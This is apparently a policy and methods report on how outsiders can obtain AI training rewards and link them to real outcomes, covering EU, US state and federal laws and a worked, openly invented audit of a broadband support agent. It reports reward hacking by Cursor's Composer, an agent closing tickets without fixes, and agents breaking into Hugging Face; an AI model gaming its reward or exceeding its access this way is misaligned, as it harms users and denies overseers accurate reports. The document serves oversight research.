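On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine subject to its strictest rules for online services. Researchers will be able to request ChatGPT's data from January 2027. But most people use ChatGPT to chat, and *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says it is unclear how far the rules extend beyond search. It argues that the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) interprets the decision as covering only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information.

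The answer will affect whether a researcher could study flattery. Harm to mental well-being is one of the DSA's systemic risks, so a researcher could reasonably ask for the A/B tests of an update like the one in April 2025. Asking how much weight the thumbs-up reward had in training would be harder to justify, because the researcher would have to persuade the regulator that the weight is "data", that it concerns the regulated service and that OpenAI's trade secrets should not prevent access. Nobody has yet tested any of these points.

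### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, heavily regulates "high-risk" systems in areas such as policing, hiring, lending and medical devices. Developers must state in technical documentation what the system is "designed to optimise for". National authorities can demand this documentation, the training data and, in some cases, the source code.

Customers get less information. The instructions they receive must describe the system's purpose and accuracy, but the Act does not expressly require them to name the label the system was trained to predict. A hospital could therefore learn that a risk score was accurate without learning that it had been trained to predict cost.

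High-risk systems must also log their operation automatically. Developers and customers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months would be enough for most sepsis audits, but ProPublica followed defendants for two years. A court that deleted its logs after six months would leave an auditor with nothing to match to later arrests.

The Act requires developers to keep collecting and analysing data on a system's performance after they sell it. This is the duty closest to an outcome audit, but a developer could meet it by checking the system only against its original label, such as doctors' orders for a sepsis alert.

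Developers must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Incident reports are poorly suited to finding wrong objectives because these usually cause small harms to many people. No single patient's record would have shown that the hospital score was biased. But serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a developer might have to report discrimination after an audit found it.

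None of these duties applied in December 2026. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as policing and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

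### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The postponement for high-risk systems does not affect the separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document how they trained them, including what each model is "designed to optimise for". They must give this documentation to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request.

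Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines. It can also demand further information and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. These are the strongest legal powers any outsider has to examine a training reward. But a developer might describe its objective as "helpful, honest and safe replies" and leave out the reward signals and their weights. The AI Office would need to ask for those specifically and show why it needed them. It would also have to protect any trade secrets in the answer.

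A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. The code asks companies to have independent outsiders test the most powerful models before release. A company can skip this if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if the company has tried and failed to find qualified evaluators.

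The code also calls for companies to give independent evaluators free access after release, including to the versions with the fewest safeguards and to the models' chains of thought. Companies promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally not to delay publication by more than 30 business days. These publication terms are better than the ones METR had for its investigation at OpenAI. But the code provides access to finished models, and does not guarantee evaluators the rewards or transcripts from training.

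### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also release a report with each new model that states to what extent outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to use any. Companies can redact trade secrets but must explain the redactions as far as they can.

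Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow: losing control of a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around safety controls can also count, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so it is uncertain whether a similar incident would qualify.

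The public can't use California's open-records law to obtain these reports, but the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. In Florida, by contrast, ProPublica used the open-records law to get its COMPAS scores.

New York's RAISE Act is also law but takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows SB 53 closely but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. A new office within the state's financial services department will oversee it. The department questioned UnitedHealth about the hospital score in 2019.

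### Who can see what

The table covers only laws that governments have already adopted.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who can see the objective | Who can see records of actions | Who can see outcomes | Can an outsider link them? | Can outsiders publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 40 | In force | Regulators; researchers may ask | Regulators and approved researchers | The same, if the company records them | Yes, with case-level data | Researchers must |
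| AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | National authorities | Customers and authorities | Customers often hold their own | Yes, for many customers | Depends on contracts and privacy law |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | AI Office | AI Office, if it shows a need | Mainly reports of serious incidents | Unlikely | Evaluators can, under the voluntary code |
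| SB 53 (California) | In force | Nobody outside | State gets incident reports | State gets incident reports | No | State publishes summaries |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Applies from January 2027 | Nobody outside | State gets incident reports | State gets incident reports | No | State publishes reports |

The Commission could use the AI Act to ask OpenAI for a model's reward and, from January, the DSA to ask how people use ChatGPT. It would then have both kinds of information an outcome audit needs, although confidentiality rules might limit how it combined or published them. But it would see only what happened inside ChatGPT, so it could learn whether a user made up with her sister only if she mentioned it there.

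### Proposals in Congress

No federal law gives outsiders comparable access to frontier AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

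- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

The SAFE AI Act could do the most to expose a wrong reward. Unlike METR's researchers at Anthropic, government evaluators could stay even if the company disliked their findings. But to audit a reward, they would need the right to see training records as well as finished models, and permission to publish at least their conclusions.

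The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Lawsuits could then give outsiders another way to see a reward, because an American court can order a company to hand over relevant documents. A company like Hugging Face could ask how the developer had trained the agents that attacked it. However, courts often keep such documents secret, and most of the draft's measures would start only 18 months after it became law.

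### Collecting data without permission

Outsiders who can't get data through the law sometimes collect it themselves by scraping a website, creating test accounts or asking users to install a browser extension. In the United States, the main criminal risk has been prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors could argue that anyone who broke a website's terms of service had broken this law.

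That risk is now smaller. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination, and a federal court ruled that breaking the sites' terms would not by itself be a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in another case the next year. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy concerns security flaws, so it may not protect a researcher looking for a wrong objective.

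Companies can still sue researchers for breach of contract or close their accounts. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of researchers at New York University whose browser extension collected political advertisements from volunteers. The company said it was protecting users' privacy, although the volunteers had agreed to take part. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had reported on hate speech on the site. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, but defending such a lawsuit may cost more than a small organisation can afford, even if it wins.

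The experiments that recorded or re-ranked X's feed also relied on browser extensions, so similar disputes could threaten outsiders' best method for studying feeds without a platform's help.

Several proposals would protect this work. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2021 and again in 2023, would have shielded researchers who collected public or donated data, provided they protected people's privacy. For AI models, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. The EU code of practice contains a similar promise, but only for independent evaluators who meet its conditions.

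These protections would help outsiders record what a system does, but browser extensions and test accounts can't show them the reward used to train it.

### The case against wider access

Privacy is the most serious objection to outside access. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic used a quiz app to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never used the app, and passed the data to a political consultancy. Google has raised a related concern about a Commission proposal to make it share search data with rival chatbots, calling the proposed safeguards "dangerously ineffective", according to MLex's *Google says privacy at risk in EU ‘overreach’*.

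The DSA's security conditions address this risk better than the informal arrangements of the past. Weller also pointed out that platforms regularly sell customers the same data they call too sensitive for researchers. But outcome audits do conflict with privacy, because they need the case-level records that reveal the most about individuals. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that researchers won't be able to share the data they receive, so others will struggle to check their results. Synthetic records like the hospital team's can help.

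Trade secrets and security are stronger objections to publishing details than to letting a trusted outsider see them. The IRS study, for example, did not need to publish the agency's selection rules. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) argues that auditors' access should match the question they are asking. An auditor checking whether a reward favours flattery needs the reward's components, their weights and some scored replies, but not the model itself, which a thief could copy and use.

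Access also costs companies, regulators and researchers money. Goanta and Iamnitchi note that most of the administrative work under the DSA falls on the Irish regulator, and that weak applications delay the others. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes how researchers with little funding need data to win a grant, but need a grant to pursue the data. A legal right to data may therefore mostly benefit large universities unless regulators or funders pay for the preparation.

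## How to test an AI agent's reward against real outcomes

Obermeyer and colleagues tested a hospital's risk score by comparing it with patients' later health. An auditor can test an AI agent in much the same way, by comparing the reward for each task with what happened afterwards. The two main differences are that developers usually calculate rewards only during training, and that an agent's actions change outcomes directly, while a risk score changes them only when someone acts on it.

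This example, including its figures, is invented to show how the audit would work. A broadband company uses an AI agent to help customers whose connections have failed. The agent can test the line, reset equipment or pass the ticket (the record of the problem) to staff. It may close a ticket when the customer confirms that the connection works, or when the customer has not replied for 24 hours. In training, the agent's developer gave it one point for each ticket it closed and nothing for a ticket it passed to staff. Customers want a connection that still works a month later. A separate network operator owns the lines and records their condition.

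The audit has six steps:

1. Obtain the exact definition of the reward and the grader, the program that calculates it.
2. Run the grader on real tickets and record the reward each would have earned.
3. Record what the agent did on each ticket and which version of the model it used.
4. Link each ticket to the condition of the customer's connection a month later.
5. Check a random sample by hand.
6. Compare the rewards with the outcomes.

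### Scoring real tickets

The auditor needs the actual rule, because a general description such as "rewards good service" would leave out that silence counts as success. If the grader is an AI model, the auditor also needs its version and instructions, because another model might give different scores.

Some developers already keep detailed records of rewards in training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained in 147 simulated environments, each with its own tasks and rewards. Every one to three days, its developers checked between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions for large groups with exactly the same score, which usually meant that the model could earn that score by always giving the same answer. They also reconstructed the work from the three best sessions in each environment to see what the model did. Such checks can find cheating in training, but they don't show what happens to users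 later.

Other developers calculate rewards from real use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns users' responses to its Composer model into rewards and can release an updated version every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They describe two cases of reward hacking:

- Cursor discarded examples in which Composer had used a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty.
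- Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits to the code. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because they notice bad work. That is probably true of obvious failures, but most of Cursor's feedback arrives within an hour, too soon to reveal a bug that causes trouble a month later.

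### Recording actions and linking outcomes

For each ticket, the auditor needs the agent's actions, how the ticket ended, the model version and the company's instructions to the agent. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that a record of only success or failure omits the actions that led to it. If the broadband company logged only closures, the auditor could not tell tickets closed after a confirmed fix from tickets closed after an unanswered message.

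The auditor should collect evidence from sources the agent can't manipulate, rather than rely on the agent's own account. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes a testing system that collects all its evidence this way. In the broadband example, the auditor would take customers' replies from the company's message system and ignore the agent's notes about whether customers were satisfied.

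The network operator identifies lines by number, so the company has to supply the line number for each ticket. Some tickets will not match a line record. Customers who cancelled their service may have no record a month later, and dropping them from the audit would remove many of the people the agent failed. A customer with a working line may still have no working connection because of a faulty router, so reviewers also need to phone a sample of customers.

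### How many tickets to check

The auditor wants to compare two versions of the agent and detect a difference of five percentage points. If p₁ and p₂ are the expected shares of working connections, the number of tickets to check for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With expected shares of 70% and 75%, n is about 1,250. The company's total number of tickets hardly affects n, so a much larger company would need about the same sample.

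A simple random sample of that size would contain only about 125 tickets that the agent passed to staff, because these make up a tenth of the total. To include more of them, the auditor can use stratified sampling, which means dividing the tickets into groups, sampling each group at random and weighting its results by the group's size. Stratified sampling is also slightly more precise, so 1,200 tickets are enough. The auditor samples 600 confirmed fixes, 300 tickets closed after silence and 300 passed to staff.

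The test should include tickets that earned no reward, because checking only the cases a system has flagged can mislead. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) gives an example in which a language model labelled 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not. The model missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote, and the missed jobs paid more, so a study using its labels would have understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%. A check of only the jobs the model labelled remote would have found that about 95% of them were remote, and would not have revealed the missed jobs.

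Farahat recommends a pilot of 150 to 300 records, followed by a larger sample that concentrates on groups that are large or have varied results. The standard formula, Neyman allocation, makes each group's sample proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. For the broadband company, the formula would give about 630 confirmed fixes, 430 silent closures and 140 tickets passed to staff. This division is best for estimating the overall share of working connections, but the auditor keeps the sample of tickets passed to staff at 300 to get a reliable figure for that group too.

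### Hiding the reward from reviewers

Reviewers who know that a ticket earned a reward may give the agent the benefit of the doubt. In Farahat's study, one person classified 200 job advertisements with the salaries visible and later classified them again with the salaries hidden. The person's judgements about which jobs were remote tracked pay about three times as steeply when the salaries were visible. This evidence is weak because it comes from one reader and the size of the effect is very uncertain. A language model that did the same task showed no such effect. But hiding the reward from reviewers takes little effort, so it is worth doing.

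In the broadband audit, the reviewers should see the customer's original complaint, the line record and the customer's answers on the phone. They should not see the agent's messages, because those would reveal how the ticket ended and therefore the reward. They should also not know which version handled the ticket.

Hiding information from reviewers can remove evidence they need. Farahat first hid every sentence that mentioned pay, but in 6% to 12% of the advertisements this also hid the evidence of remote work. Reviewers also need a written definition of success. Farahat's two readers, a person and a language model, initially agreed on only 67% to 73% of the advertisements, mostly because they defined remote work differently. The broadband auditor would have to decide in advance whether a connection that drops once a week counts as working.

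### Comparing the reward with the outcome

Version A of the agent handled 40,000 tickets in a month. The table shows what the reviewers found.

| How the ticket ended | Share of tickets | Reward | Tickets reviewed | Connection working a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer confirmed the fix | 60% | 1 | 600 | 510 (85%) |
| Agent closed it after silence | 30% | 1 | 300 | 120 (40%) |
| Agent passed it to staff | 10% | 0 | 300 | 180 (60%) |

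The estimated share of working connections is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 69%. The standard error is the square root of the sum of W²p(1 − p)/n across the groups, where W is a group's share of all tickets, p is the share of those tickets with a working connection, and n is the number of those tickets reviewed. It is 1.25 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 66.5% to 71.5%.

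Both kinds of closure earned the agent one point, yet the connection worked in 85% of one group and 40% of the other. This difference is better evidence that the reward is wrong than the agent's 90% reward rate, which does not prove it because some faults are impossible to fix. The comparison is the calibration test again, with groups defined by what the agent did instead of by race or neighbourhood.

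Passing a ticket to staff earned the agent no reward, but it had better results than closing the ticket when the customer stopped replying. However, the customers who stopped replying may have had harder faults. To find out, the company could take the tickets the agent is about to close for lack of a reply, pass a random half of them to staff and compare the results.

Missing outcomes could matter more than sampling error. If reviewers could not determine the outcome for 10% of the tickets they chose in each group, and the figures above describe the rest, the true share could be anywhere from 62% to 72% before accounting for sampling error. Farahat recommends reporting both extremes.

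The company might also have a language model judge the outcome of all 40,000 tickets. Suppose it classifies 80% of connections as working, both overall and in the weighted sample, where the reviewers found 69%. The auditor would subtract the 11-point gap from the model's overall figure. This correction works even if the model's mistakes are not random, but the size of the human sample still limits its precision.

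### Two versions with different rewards

The developer trains version B from the same starting model and on the same tasks as version A, but gives it a point only when the customer confirms the fix. The company then assigns each new ticket at random to one of the two versions until each has handled 40,000, which takes two months. For simplicity, version A's results are the same as before.

| | Version A, rewarded for any closure | Version B, rewarded for confirmed fixes |
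|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed | 90% | 80% |
| Fixes confirmed by the customer | 60% | 70% |
| Tickets passed to staff | 10% | 20% |
| Working a month later, confirmed fixes | 85% | 82% |
| Working a month later, closed after silence | 40% | 40% |
| Working a month later, passed to staff | 60% | 63% |
| Working a month later, all tickets | 69% | 74% |

The share of customers who ended up with a working connection was five percentage points higher with version B than with version A (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 8.5). But a developer who judged the versions by the original reward would have kept version A because it closed more tickets.

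Because customers were assigned at random, differences between them are unlikely to explain the result. The change of reward is the most likely cause, but two models trained on the same reward can behave differently because training involves chance. A careful auditor would therefore ask for several training runs with each reward.

The fall from 85% to 82% among confirmed fixes could easily be chance. But the auditor would also expect it if version B had learned to pressure customers into saying their connection worked, so someone should read those conversations.

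#### What would have happened otherwise

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* argues that evaluators should treat a deployed system as an intervention and ask how it changes decisions and outcomes. It describes an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether judges saw a defendant's risk score. The scores had a negligible overall effect on the judges' decisions, which a test of the scores' accuracy would not have revealed.

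The broadband company can similarly ask how customers would fare without the agent. Some connections recover on their own, and staff would fix others. Sending a random share of tickets straight to staff would show whether 69% is better or worse than the result without the agent.

Results from a small trial can also fail to hold when everyone uses a system. The same paper cites a digital health programme that did well in a pilot but failed in a larger trial, because a limited staff could not help so many patients promptly. Version B could have the same problem. The two versions together pass 12,000 tickets to staff during the trial, but if version B handled all 80,000 tickets, staff would receive 16,000 and might fix a smaller share.

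### Checking whether the reward tracks the wrong outcome

A reward may go with an outcome that nobody wants. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Predictive Algorithms*, developed a test of whether a score predicts intended outcomes better than forbidden ones. For example, a law school might want a score that predicts academic success and not race. With one intended outcome and one forbidden one, both of them yes-or-no, the test works like this:

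1. Use a separate set of data to convert the score into a probability for each outcome. Each outcome gets its own conversion formula.
2. For each person, calculate the prediction error (the "loss") for both outcomes, and subtract the intended outcome's loss from the forbidden one's.
3. Test whether these differences are typically greater than zero. If they are, the score passes.

For each person, the evaluator ranks the losses for the M intended outcomes and the forbidden outcome from smallest to largest. If the score predicted every outcome equally well, the forbidden outcome's average rank would be (M + 2)/2. The score passes if the average rank is significantly higher than that. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small.

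Coston tried the test on a model that used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students' first-year grades would be above the median. The model passed when the forbidden outcome was gender but failed when it was race. Race was the best-predicted of four outcomes for 91% of students. COMPAS, the criminal risk score, failed when the forbidden outcome was being under 25, and its result for race was borderline.

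A weakness of the test that matters for rewards is that it compares raw losses, which tend to be small when nearly everyone has the same outcome. In the law school data, 93% of students were white, so a model that gave every student a 93% chance of being white would have a low loss without using any information about individual students. First-year grades were split at the median, so giving every student the same chance of high grades would be no better than a coin toss.

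The law school result still looks sound, because the model was also much better at ranking students by race than by first-year grades (AUROC 0.89 against 0.63). The COMPAS result for age is less convincing. The score ranked defendants slightly better by new arrests than by age (0.70 against 0.69), and it may have failed the test largely because relatively few defendants were under 25.

To adapt the test to an agent, the auditor can use the reward as the score and measure how much better it predicts outcomes than guessing the average does. The auditor should also choose the forbidden outcomes before seeing the data. For the broadband company, one forbidden outcome would be a customer giving up with the fault unfixed. Suppose this happens in 55% of version A's silent closures and 5% of its other tickets. Knowing the reward then reduces the squared error by 0.4% when predicting a working connection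 and by 1.6% when predicting that the customer gives up, so the reward predicts both outcomes poorly but predicts the forbidden one better.

Training could change the result. Before training, an agent may close tickets mainly when it has fixed the fault, so a closure is a good sign of a fix. Once training rewards closures, the agent may find ways to close tickets without fixing the fault. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The auditor needs to test tickets handled by the trained agent, and ideally by an earlier copy as well.

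### Why agents are harder to audit than risk scores

The hospital score had one target variable, but an agent may have learned from hundreds of rewards. Possibly none of them involved broadband tickets, because a company can instruct a general model to handle customer service without training it for that job. If the agent closes tickets too early, it may have learned to do this from coding tasks that rewarded it for finishing quickly.

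An audit of the tickets would still show the harm, but not which reward had caused it. The developer could retrain the model without a suspect group of tasks and see whether the habit disappeared. Testing each of 147 environments this way would take 147 training runs, so the auditor would have to start with the ones that reward similar shortcuts.

Frequent updates can also leave too few tickets per version to audit. If the broadband company released a new version every five hours, as Cursor has, each version would handle only about 280 of the 40,000 monthly tickets, far fewer than the 1,200 the audit needs. The auditor could combine tickets from versions trained on the same reward, but this would not show whether the latest version was safe to use. The company could instead keep one version unchanged for a month and send it a random share of tickets.

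A general assistant does many kinds of work, each with its own outcome and delay. Checking 20 kinds of task as precisely as the broadband tickets would take 24,000 reviews for each version, and some tasks may be too rare to sample at all. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) proposes adding test tasks selectively when an agent's existing logs are not enough, and evaluates the method in two simple simulations and on driving records from Waymo. A broadband auditor could open test accounts and connect faulty routers to see whether the agent could fix an unusual fault, but this would not show whether real customers would give up.

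The records may also belong to organisations that don't know about each other. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for agents that run on a vendor-hosted model. The vendor can see the calls to the model and the account behind them, but not what the agent does elsewhere. The people affected see those actions but can't tell which vendor or account was responsible. In the Hugging Face break-in, investigators identified OpenAI's agents as the source only when the two companies' separate investigations connected.

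### Proposals for better access

#### Agent identifiers

An identifier attached to an agent's messages and requests would help an auditor link its actions to outcome records held by someone else. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that identifiers could also carry information about the underlying model. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains why existing tools are not enough. Access tokens from online services each apply to only one service, so they can't connect an agent's activity across several companies or link the agent to others it has created. Internet addresses can change, and several users may share one.

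*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish individual copies of an agent. An outcome audit would also need a task number and the exact model version. The broadband company's own ticket numbers are enough for its agent, but a personal assistant that deals with a bank, an airline and a landlord would need an identifier that all three recorded.

Criminals could steal identifiers or use leaked records to target particular users. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that it was too early to know whether identifier schemes would work at scale.

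Chocron and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a permanent identifier. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive phrase, such as an unusual reference code, into something the agent will read. The vendor then searches its logs from around that time for the phrase. The method worked almost perfectly in tests where the agent's owner was not trying to evade detection. It suits investigating an agent that is still active, but it can't link last month's tickets to today's outcomes.

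#### Shared logs

Better logs would help auditors reconstruct what an agent did. *Auditable Agents* (2026) says that this can't be established with confidence for most deployed systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build logs of inputs, tool use, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, and companies that use agents to protect those logs from tampering. An auditor could do most of the broadband audit with such logs, but the list does not include the reward, so the developer would have to add it or supply the grader.

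Logs also have to be kept until the outcomes are known. *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that delayed effects may require companies to keep logs well after an agent has stopped running. It also reports that some providers let business customers turn logging off, and that Google's version of this option still kept records for 72 hours. Those records would be gone weeks before anyone could check whether a connection still worked after a month.

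#### Secure data rooms

The most sensitive parts of the audit could take place in a secure data room, a controlled computer system where approved researchers can analyse records without taking copies away. The developer could run its grader there without publishing it, and the broadband company and the network operator could match their records using scrambled line numbers. Only totals, such as the figures in the tables above, would leave the room.

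This would answer many objections based on privacy and trade secrets. But the auditor would still need authority to choose the sample and check that the developer had supplied the real grader. Reviewers would also have to contact some customers, so the audit could not be completely anonymous.

#### Flaw reporting

An auditor can use reports from users to decide where to look. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that they collected very different information. Most recorded a model's name but had no standard field for its version or how the person had accessed it, such as through a website or another company's product. Without those details, an auditor can't match a report to a particular reward. Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one standardised report to several developers and incident databases.

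A few reports of tickets closed overnight would give the broadband company enough reason to sample silent closures separately. But the company could not use those reports to estimate how often such closures fail, because customers who have given up on getting help are among the least likely to file a report.
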